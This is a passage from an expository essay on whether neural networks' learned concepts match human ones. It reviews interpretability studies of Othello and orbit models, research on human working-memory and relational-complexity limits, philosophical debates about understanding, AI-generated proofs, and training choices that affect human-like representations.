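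A network that has a record of the board may not rely on it when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Othello networks further on small datasets that gave every possible board a random label of 0 or 1. A network that relies on its record of the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.703 on this test, and a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.708. The Othello-trained transformer was also worse at giving different boards different labels (0.624 against 0.843).

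The networks tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often made mistakes that left the legal moves unchanged. This abstraction is coarser than the human one, but sensible for a learner that only has to predict legal moves.

### Orbits with and without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits discovers gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an r² above 0.9999.

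According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force and then had a program search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb instead of one law.

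Force may be an unfair quantity to look for. A planet's mass hardly affects its path when its sun is much heavier, so a network that only predicts paths gains little accuracy from representing that mass, which is needed to calculate the force. But this can't explain a formula that leaves out distance.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together, but learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to handle its own small errors.

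The networks then predicted orbits well, but the concepts they formed depended on how many earlier positions they received. With 100 earlier positions, a network represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (r² of about 0.998) and the force less accurately (about 0.9). This resembles the approach of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. With only the last two positions, a network represented the force more accurately (r² of about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

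Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and gravity determines the acceleration. A network that can't see the whole curve has to calculate something like this. One that can see it does better to fit an ellipse, which is less sensitive to noise, and the networks with longer histories did predict more accurately.

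Here a tighter limit led to Newton's concept, and more information led to a different concept that people also have. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. They also used a simpler problem than Vafa's group, with a fixed strength of gravity and no planetary masses to work out. Like McGrath's probes, theirs could find only quantities the researchers had thought to look for.

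### Cases that changed category

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Researchers found a human concept | Material and king safety in AlphaZero; rotation in modular arithmetic; "mine" and "yours" in Othello; ellipses and forces in Liu's networks |
| People learned a new concept | The AlphaZero concepts taught to four grandmasters |
| Researchers found no tidy concept | Forces in Vafa's network; the multiplication runs in which Nguyen didn't find the mechanism; most of the candidate vectors from AlphaZero |

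Multiplication and Othello would once have belonged in the bottom row, and they moved to the top when researchers described the same kind of network differently. The orbits moved only when Liu and colleagues changed the training. Some of the remaining cases may therefore be familiar concepts that researchers have not yet recognized, while others may be collections of shortcuts with no single concept behind them.

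The top row probably overstates convergence. Researchers tend to stop looking once they find something familiar, and they chose modular arithmetic and orbits because people already had good theories of both. Chess is the only case here in which the network has learned more about its subject than the experts have, and the only one that has given people new concepts to learn.

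## How much complexity people can grasp

The grandmasters learned only AlphaZero concepts that Schut and colleagues had already screened for teachability, so we can't infer from their success how complicated a concept must be before people fail to learn it. We might be able to state a concept in plain English and still not grasp it, because it relates more things than we can keep in mind at once or takes more steps than anyone has time to work through.

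### Seven items or four

George Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed several measurements of how much people can take in. Listeners identifying tones by pitch managed about 2.5 bits per judgement, enough to tell roughly six tones apart. People could also repeat a list of about seven items, and the amount of information in each item made surprisingly little difference. Miller called these items "chunks". A familiar word counts as one chunk, just as a single letter does.

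A person can therefore remember more by packing more into each chunk. Someone who learns to read every three binary digits as one number from 0 to 7 can store 101 as 5. Miller describes a man who practised such codes until he could repeat 40 binary digits in a row.

More recent estimates are lower. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan argues that young adults can hold only three to five meaningful items in a central memory store. Both figures can be right if people reach Miller's seven with help from grouping and long-term memory. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan stopped people from silently rehearsing a list of words. The participants then recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair they had learned well.

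Researchers still disagree about the exact capacity of working memory, and part of the disagreement is about what to count. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compares Cowan's model with a rival model that has seven units. Either capacity is far smaller than the 320 values that a small version of ESM-2 uses to represent each amino acid.

### From one variable to four

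Remembering four things is easier than understanding how they depend on one another. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) argues that the limit on how much people can process at once is better measured by the number of related variables than by the number of items. A task's relational complexity is the number of variables that a person must consider together at the hardest step of the easiest method available to people.

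Halford and colleagues estimate that adults can handle about one four-variable relation at a time, though they call this a soft limit. "Fido is a dog" has one variable, since only the animal can change. "A whale is bigger than a dolphin" has two, and the sum 3 + 2 = 5 has three. The proportion 3/4 = 6/8 has four, because we need three of its numbers to work out the other.

A long task can be simple on this measure. Counting a box of peas takes many steps, but none of them is hard. A short sentence can be much harder, as in their example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." Readers have to work out who saw, who met and who slept at the same time. The same facts are easy to follow in a different order: the man saw the girl, who met the boy, who slept.

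Some relations also have fewer interacting variables than they seem to. Suppose John plays tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark plays soccer at the park. These facts involve a person, a game and a place, but the game alone determines the place, so we can record them in two lists, one of who plays what and one of where each game takes place. If Mark also plays soccer at the school, the two lists would wrongly allow John to play soccer there too, so we have to consider all three variables together.

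### Cakes on a bar chart

To measure the limit, researchers need a task that people can't break into smaller parts. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference might be stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes, which would be a two-way interaction. If this difference in preference between carrot and chocolate were larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, the interaction would be three-way.

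The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting such data. They saw bar charts of invented results and had to complete a written description so that it matched the bars. Every variable had two values, so a two-way chart had four bars and a five-way chart had 32. The researchers timed each answer and then asked how confident the participant was.

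Performance and confidence both fell as the interactions became more complex. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. The researchers compared each four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems that had as many bars and about as many words, so the amount of reading doesn't explain the drop from three-way to four-way. After the harder problems, participants said things like "I kept losing information", according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press release about the study.

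Experts seem to know roughly what their limit is. Halford and colleagues had earlier asked 30 academics and graduate students to name the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way.

The figure of four is approximate because the two papers count variables differently. In 1998, Halford and colleagues counted the outcome as a variable, so a three-way interaction had four. By that count, the four-way problems in the 2005 paper had five. The 2005 materials encouraged people to treat a difference, such as a preference for fresh cakes, as a single thing, which probably reduced the count by one. Bar charts may also add their own difficulty, since people often miss surprising relationships in graphs with only four values.

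Later experiments without charts show a similar decline. *Relational Integration Demands Are Tracked by Temporally Delayed Neural Representations* (Robinson, Cocchi and colleagues, 2025) asked people to name the missing shape in small puzzles like sudoku, where each of four shapes could appear only once in any row or column. The easiest puzzles required using one row or column, the next level required a row and a column together, and the hardest required several of each. Average accuracy on the three levels was 97%, 87% and 66% in a group of 40 people, and 95%, 81% and 56% in a second group of 45. Guessing would give 25%.

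Participants had only about five seconds to study each puzzle. In the second group, brain activity differed with the level of complexity 2.5 to 4.1 seconds after the puzzle appeared, and the puzzle disappeared after 4.5 seconds. Many participants might have solved the hardest puzzles with another minute and a pencil. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what people can combine quickly, but much weaker evidence of what they can eventually understand.

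The measure seems to capture something that different tasks have in common. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* reports that a single factor accounted for 63.9% of the variation in people's scores on three tasks (these puzzles, a sentence task and a task about orderings). If the three tasks were equally related, any two would correlate at about 0.46. General intelligence could explain part of that correlation.

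Klaus Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, proposes instead that the limit is on temporary links between things, not on the things themselves. In his experiments, people who had just read a list of words often gave the wrong word from the list but very rarely gave a word that wasn't on it. They remembered the words but lost track of where each one belonged. This could help explain why relations are harder than lists, since a relation consists of such links.

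Margaret Chalmers and Brendan McGonigle made a more basic objection in a commentary published with the 1998 article. Children of about seven can put eight objects in order of size. By their reading of the theory, fixing the place of every object should require an eight-variable relation, which is far more than even an adult can handle. But the children can compare two objects at a time. Chalmers and McGonigle conclude that minds avoid heavy loads by working serially, so a theory of what people can hold all at once doesn't describe how they actually think. The example shows how little the limit on a single step restricts the whole task, but it doesn't refute Halford and colleagues, who already allow for step-by-step methods.

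### Five bits and one tally

The odd-and-even rule for the blocks shows this more clearly if it is extended to five yes-or-no properties. Each property is written as a bit, and the answer is "odd" if an odd number of the bits are 1. This is a pure five-way interaction, so knowing any four of the bits gives no clue to the answer. A chart of all 32 cases would show tall and short bars with no visible trend, and the participants in 2005 would presumably have been unable to interpret it.

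Yet anyone can work out whether the number of 1s is odd or even by keeping one running tally. The tally starts at "even" and switches at each 1 in the sequence. For 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the tally after each bit is odd, odd, even, odd, odd. Each step relates only three things: the old tally, the next bit and the new tally. The method works for thirty bits or a million.

The two-lists trick from the soccer example would not have led us to this method. The five bits and the answer make six variables, and a list that leaves out any one of them contains every combination of the other five, so it rules nothing out. We can split the rule into simpler parts only by adding a variable, the tally, that was not in the original description. A concept may therefore look too complex only because we lack the right intermediate idea.

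Halford and colleagues call this method of getting around the limit "segmentation". The other method is "conceptual chunking", in which people treat several related variables as one. Speed relates distance and time, which makes three variables, but a driver can read it off a dial as a single number. We can then define acceleration as how quickly speed changes, chunk that too, and define force as mass times acceleration. Physics students learn complicated ideas this way without handling more than about four variables at once.

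Each method has drawbacks. A driver can't tell from the dial how the speed would change if the distance doubled and the time halved without unpacking the chunk. Forming chunks also takes practice, because the same parts have to occur together repeatedly. Chunks can also fail when memory is heavily loaded. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes experiments in which people recalled fewer of the larger chunks than they would if memory were limited only by the number of chunks.

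Segmenting a problem requires a plan, and making the plan may overload us. Halford and colleagues give a puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Five days before Friday is Sunday, so the day before yesterday was Sunday, today is Tuesday, and tomorrow is Wednesday. The counting is easy, and nearly all the effort goes into deciding what to count from. People who can't find a plan may fall back on a simpler version of the problem that leaves out some of the interactions. They will then be right in most cases and may not notice the cases they get wrong.

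### Rules with no short summary

An example shows what would defeat both methods. Thirty yes-or-no properties are split between two people, fifteen each. If the rule is whether the number of yeses is odd or even, the first person can report a single word, and the second can work out the answer. But most possible rules on thirty properties are arbitrary tables of answers. For nearly all of these, the first person would have to report all fifteen properties, because each of the 32,768 possible patterns requires a different response from the second.

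Chunking and segmentation both depend on abstracting some of the variables while keeping whatever information the rest of the problem needs. Neither method works on a relation when every adequate abstraction of its parts is too large for a person to hold in mind.

A machine that predicts new cases well can't have learned just a table of arbitrary entries, because knowing half the rows of such a table gives no clue to the others. What it learned must have some structure. The worrying possibility is that some concepts are regular enough for a machine to learn, but their parts interact so much that following them means keeping track of dozens of quantities at each step.

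A network's design allows for concepts that depend on many values at once, since each layer passes hundreds or thousands of values to the next. But the network may not need them all at once. If the values form small groups that do separate jobs, people could study one group at a time, which is what researchers hope to do with sparse autoencoders. The modular addition networks worked this way, using a few frequencies that could each be understood alone. Nobody has yet shown that a network contains a useful concept that can't be divided like this. Such a concept would be hard to recognise, because it would look much like one for which researchers had not found the right intermediate idea.

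People could also fail to grasp a concept that has few interactions but too many parts. Suppose a network distinguishes men's retinas from women's by adding up 10,000 faint cues, each with its own weight. A person could do this by keeping a running total on paper, which would take about 28 hours at ten seconds per cue. The method is easy to state, but nobody could look at a retina and see the answer. If no group of cues meant anything by itself, people couldn't simplify the task by chunking the cues either.

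### Notation, computers and colleagues

In *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Graeme Halford draws a bold conclusion from his results: if the world had five dimensions, we would not be able to understand it. But mathematicians calculate in five dimensions all the time. The distance of a point from the origin is

d = √(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² + x₅²)

and a student can work it out by squaring one coordinate at a time and keeping a running total. Hardly anyone can picture the result. Whether the student understands five-dimensional space depends on whether understanding requires a picture, or only the ability to answer questions and explain the answers.

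Notation reduces how much people have to hold in memory. It lets them check one line at a time, and a good symbol works as a chunk that anyone can unpack later. Computers also reduce the load on memory by handling long calculations, and they let people change one variable and see what happens, which is how researchers test their guesses about a network. But neither notation nor computers shorten an explanation that is inherently long.

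Division of labour has a similar limit. No single engineer has to understand every part of an airliner, because the team that designs the wing can treat the engine as a box with known properties, such as weight and thrust. This works when a short summary of each part is enough for everyone else. For an arbitrary rule on thirty properties, two people would do no better than one, since the second would need to know everything the first knew. A group can understand far more than any of its members, but mainly when the subject can be divided into parts with short summaries, as chunking also requires.

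### Closed minds and universal explainers

Some philosophers think that people could never grasp certain truths, however much help they had. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. His example is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He argues that neither introspection, which shows us only the experience, nor study of the brain, which shows us only physical processes, could give us the concept that connects the two. Jerry Fodor had argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that any mind with built-in structure probably has limits of this kind. A rat can't learn quantum mechanics, and it would be odd if humans were the first species without such limits.

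The physicist David Deutsch, however, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be understood. His argument draws on the theory of computation. A simple machine with enough memory can run any program that any other computer can run, and a person with enough paper can imitate that machine. He concludes that a cleverer mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and that we can increase both with technology.

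Deutsch answers Fodor well by pointing out that a computer's circuits are fixed, yet they can run programs nobody had thought of when engineers designed them. Built-in structure therefore doesn't imply a limited repertoire. The comparison with rats is also weaker than it looks, because rats have no writing or algebra. There may be a threshold beyond which a mind can extend itself indefinitely, and we may have crossed it. But we can't conclude from the theory of computation that we have crossed every such threshold for understanding, because running a program isn't the same as understanding it.

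Calculating a prediction of the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 by hand, at one multiplication and addition per second, day and night, would take about 95 years for a single amino acid. The person would then have the network's answer but no idea why it was right. Deutsch's claim is about explanations, not calculations, so he would expect a creative person to look for a shorter account. His claim therefore depends on the assumption that a short enough account exists.

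McGinn's claim that some questions are closed to human minds is hard to test because repeated failure looks the same whether a question is closed to us or merely difficult, and nobody can give an example of a thought that people can't have. Researchers studying machine concepts are better placed because they have a system that uses the concept. If many well-designed attempts to teach people the concept didn't help them predict what the system will do, that would be some evidence that the concept is beyond us, though a better teacher might still succeed.

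Deutsch also allows people as much time and memory as they need, but real people have limited amounts of both. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion words in 60 years. A single reader could not finish a longer explanation, even if every sentence were clear. Much shorter ones are also out of reach in practice, because readers forget and have other things to do. Griffiths counted limited time among the constraints that shape human thought. For a reader, it may matter more than the four-variable limit, which a good explanation can often avoid. Even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand in principle, Olah's microscope could still fail because the explanations take too long to learn.

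### An AI proof that experts understood

A mathematical proof in 2026 was a small test of how much complexity people can grasp. In 2009, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured, roughly, that if a low-degree polynomial in many yes-or-no variables varies noticeably in value, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced that the company's research system, running an Anthropic model, had found a proof. Although he had not yet understood the proof himself, Aaronson (2026) reported two days later, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, that human experts had gone through it and understood it, and that four of them had already written an exposition.

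Other AI proofs have been harder to absorb. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by Aaronson, reports that almost nobody had understood any of the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026 by the day after their release. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years on one of the problems and called a central construction in its proof "some alien craziness". She had only just started reading, and she also complained that the paper was very badly written. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, is 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Reading it at ten seconds a line for eight hours a day would take more than 16 years. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas. The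 ideas may be far shorter than the code, which must include details that a mathematician would skip.

These cases have made it easier to see that checking a proof is different from understanding it. Machines can now produce proofs that no one understands, so Sanderson, in *If math is more than proof* (2026), suggests giving mathematicians academic credit for "motivated explanations" of results. Letovsky, who once studied how programmers make sense of code, hopes in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) that lessons from software will help with proofs.

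The Aaronson–Ambainis proof shows that a machine can solve a problem that specialists had failed to solve and still produce a solution they can follow, but it is weak evidence about machine concepts in general. People had already stated the conjecture in their own terms, and the model had learned mathematics largely from human writing. Above all, a proof has to consist of steps that a reader can check one at a time, so it is already divided into the kind of pieces people handle best. A network that predicts protein structure or chooses a chess move doesn't have to divide its reasoning this way.

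## Which features of training push concepts toward or away from ours

Developers choose a network's training data, size and task, so they have some influence over whether its concepts resemble ours. Comparing finished models reveals little about which of these choices matters, because two models usually differ in many ways. A few researchers have instead tried to change one feature of training while keeping the rest the same.

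### Photographs, satellite images and cells

If the world largely fixes which concepts are useful, networks trained on very different images should still have a lot in common. But if concepts depend on the learner's data, a network trained only on images of cells should represent everyday scenes in a less human-like way.

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) tested this with DINOv3, a vision network that learns without labels. They trained three 300-million-parameter copies from scratch on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. They then showed the networks photographs that people had viewed while a scanner recorded their brain activity.

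The main measure was how well a network's activity predicted the brain's. A second score measured whether the network's early layers best matched brain areas near the primary visual cortex and its later layers best matched areas further away. A third score did the same for early and late moments in the brain's response.

Training raised all three scores whichever images the network saw, which suggests that some visual features are useful for almost any image. But the network trained on everyday photographs scored highest on all three. It had an advantage even in the primary visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges.

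The test favoured that network, because the people in the scanner were looking at everyday scenes, which the other two networks had never seen. To find out whether the cell network has unfamiliar concepts of cells, researchers would have to compare it with biologists looking at cells.

Choosing labels with people in mind has a less certain effect. Ecoset is a collection of photographs whose designers hoped it would make networks see more as people do. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) compared four network designs trained on Ecoset's 565 categories with the same designs trained on ImageNet's 1,000. They conclude that the Ecoset networks matched people's odd-one-out choices less well, but in their figures the Ecoset networks did better in six of the twelve comparisons and the ImageNet networks did better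 in the other six. ImageNet's biggest lead (92% against 64%) was on a test of the boundaries between ImageNet's own categories.

### Larger networks and longer training

Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to approach a single best representation. If human brains approximate it too, larger networks should become more like them. The opposing view is that a larger network has room for distinctions that people drop.

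Raugel and colleagues trained four sizes of DINOv3 on the same 1.7 billion photographs. The networks' average score for predicting brain activity rose from 0.096 at 21 million parameters to 0.107 at 1.1 billion, so a network about 50 times as large scored only 11% higher. The gains were mostly in frontal areas of the brain rather than early visual ones. Training had a much bigger effect, roughly tripling the score of a 7-billion-parameter network. The score reached half its final value after about 2% of the training, but the match with frontal areas took much longer to develop than the one with early visual areas.

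The small gain from size may be partly an artefact of larger networks' greater width. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies of language models and brain scans. One of these studies corrected for width by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same width and design, and the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

Size had the opposite effect in networks that Muttenthaler's group trained to label ImageNet photographs. A network with 22 million parameters made the same odd-one-out choice as people 39.3% of the time. For networks with 87 million and 305 million parameters, the figures were 34.9% and 34.8%, barely better than guessing. This may be because a network can label photographs correctly without representing dogs as more like fish than like cars, and a larger network is less constrained to represent such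 relationships. If so, the effect of size depends on what the network has to learn.

### A wider range of goals

On both views, a wider range of goals should make a learner's concepts more like ours. Huh and colleagues' argument about training on many tasks and the general-agents theorem both support this prediction. The two views differ on whether such a learner would also form many concepts we lack, and a higher human-likeness score wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

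The evidence on language models is mixed. Instruction tuning trains a model on many kinds of task, and one study in López-Cardona and colleagues' review found that it improved predictions of brain activity by an average of 6%. Another found no significant benefit after controlling for model size. Training only on summarising stories also made models more brain-like, so the variety of tasks may not be what matters. Instruction tuning also changes the data, often by adding examples that people wrote. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one network on the same data and vary only the number of goals.

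### Board first or moves first

Chess games provide a way to change the order of data without changing its content. In classical information theory, the order makes no difference to the total:

H(moves) + H(board | moves) = H(board) + H(moves | board)

Here H is again entropy, and the vertical bar means "once we know". But this assumes unlimited computing power, and a real learner may find one order much harder than the other.

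Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on games from Lichess, an online chess site. In one version of the data, each game's moves came before its final position, so a network could work out the position by applying the moves in order. In the other, the position came first, and the network had to infer what kind of game could have led to it.

With little computing power, the order made no difference, probably because the networks learned only surface patterns. With more, the networks that saw the board first made worse predictions but had higher epiplexity, meaning they learned more structure. Finzi and colleagues think the harder order forced these networks to develop richer representations of the board. They infer this from the amount of structure, and the experiment didn't compare the representations with chess players' concepts.

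Over the range tested, order mattered more as learners gained computing power, though a learner with unlimited power could ignore it. The result counts against the idea that order matters less as learners improve.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The order in which a network learns concepts may also affect how it stores them. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, point out that children learn arithmetic before calculus, while a language model is trained on both at once and may develop a separate kind of arithmetic for each use. In their tests, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers three times out of three, but was wrong every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but it could have either one method of adding or several that all work.

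Kumar and colleagues studied the question in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network draws one picture by taking the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and outputting the colour there. Every neuron also has an activity level at each point, so researchers can display its activity as a picture.

The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from a set of 15. The site then made small random changes to the networks behind the chosen pictures. Nobody set a target, but over many generations visitors bred some pictures of recognisable objects, including a skull. The researchers took the skull network's design, gave it new random connection strengths, and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks, to draw the same skull.

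The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one connection opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. The trained network contains a patchwork of irregular patterns, and symmetry doesn't appear until the last layer. Changing any connection distorts the whole face. Two other pictures showed the same contrast, and looking at combinations of neurons didn't make the trained network look more orderly.

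They call the untidy kind of representation "fractured" and "entangled". A fractured network splits one human concept into several, such as a left eye and a right eye with nothing in common. Its distinctions are finer than ours, but not usefully so. An entangled network mixes parts of unrelated concepts, so its categories cut across ours.

This is an example of Braun and colleagues' theorem that networks can give the same answers with different representations, but it doesn't show that gradient descent caused the difference. People guided the Picbreeder search, and they like symmetrical faces, so the tidy network's human concepts may come from their taste. Its design also grew gradually from a simpler one. In a 2011 experiment that Kumar and colleagues describe, the same breeding method was used to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, without people making the selections. The resulting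 networks were more bloated than the originals, which suggests that the open-ended search matters more than the method of changing the connections.

A network that draws a single picture also has no new cases to handle, so it gains nothing from treating both eyes alike. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might unify the concepts, as grokking may do in other networks. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes keeping gradient descent and adding an autoencoder to encourage simple, regular patterns of activity like those in Picbreeder networks.

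### Teaching a network which things are alike

Developers can also train a network directly on human judgments. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), the published version of their 2024 paper. They adjusted a large vision network to predict people's odd-one-out choices for the 1,854 objects that Du and colleagues used. This "teacher" network then judged a huge number of new sets of three photographs, and the researchers trained other networks to match its judgments.

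Seven of these networks were tested against new choices from 473 people. The percentages show how often each network agreed with the majority, and the last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| The three photographs show | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| three different categories | 35–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| one category | 41–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
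| two of one category and one of another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |

Most of the networks already recognised the boundaries between narrow categories but did much worse on broad relationships. One network had represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. After the training, it represented lizards as similar to other animals.

Some networks already contained most of the human distinctions but weighted them differently. The researchers left SigLIP, which learned from captions, unchanged and applied a linear formula to its output. This raised its agreement with people on the original objects from 43% to 62%, where the best possible score was about 67%. The same method raised the largest label-trained network only from 35% to 44%, so that network had either lost more of the distinctions or stored them in a form that a linear formula can't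 recover.

People also change these weights to suit the context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of a dog, a canoe and a cart pulled by a horse. The dog could be the odd one out, because the other two pictures show vehicles. But when people saw the three next to a picture of a deer, they chose the canoe. The researchers calculated the similarity of two pictures as

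s = xᵀA_c y

where x and y are the pictures' representations, and A_c is a table of weights that a small network produces from the context picture c. This predicted people's choices up to 15% better than a version that ignored the context. It helped even in networks that had already had Muttenthaler's training. One representation can therefore support several cross-cutting ways of sorting, much as the Wisconsin fishermen could sort by size or by habitat.

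### Whether human-likeness costs capability

Human-like concepts usually helped networks in Muttenthaler and colleagues' tests. This matters because competition would push developers to give up such concepts if they made networks less capable. After the training, networks that saw only one labelled example of each category did better in 32 of 40 comparisons. The networks also got better at recognising types of things they hadn't seen in training, such as new breeds of dog, and their accuracy on photographs chosen to fool networks rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

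However, the 2024 version includes a control in which the teacher wasn't trained on human judgments. Most of the improvement in learning from few examples remained, so that part came from the teacher's other knowledge and the training method. The human judgments added a small but consistent benefit. Training networks directly on those judgments nearly always made them worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example.

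Stronger networks also gained less. After the training, SigLIP2, which is newer than SigLIP, still usually learned better from few examples, but its performance on unusual versions of ImageNet photographs barely changed or got worse. Results with brain recordings are also mixed. *Monkey upload* notes that earlier studies using recordings from monkeys' primary visual cortex mostly reported better performance, while Gokce and colleagues' fine-tuning slightly reduced accuracy.

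Making a network more human-like therefore seems to sacrifice little performance, but it may help the most capable networks too little for competition to preserve it. The tests also favour human concepts, because nearly all of them require a network to recognise categories that people defined. A network that predicts the weather or designs proteins might lose more performance by organising its knowledge as we do. The researchers froze the networks before testing how well they learned new categories, so it is unclear whether the human-likeness would survive further training that rewards only results. Such training could also move a language model's concepts away from human ones.

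In the table, "not isolated" marks features that the experiments changed only together with others.

| Feature of training | Effect on human-likeness | Refines or cross-cuts our categories | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs instead of satellite or cell images | Increases it | Not measured | Moderate: a controlled test, but with one kind of network and only everyday scenes |
| More capacity | Slightly increases it in DINOv3; reduces it in label-trained networks | Mostly refines, in small bottleneck examples | Moderate, but the direction varies |
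| Longer training on photographs | Increases it | Not measured | Moderate: one kind of network |
| Wider range of goals (not isolated) | Probably increases it | Refines, in theory | Weak and mixed |
| Harder order of data | Unknown | Not measured | Good for the amount of structure learned; none for human-likeness |
| Gradient descent towards a fixed target (not isolated) | May reduce it | Does both in the skull network | Weak: a few single-picture networks |
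| Direct human supervision | Increases it | Reduces cross-cutting between broad categories | Strong for vision; untested under further training |
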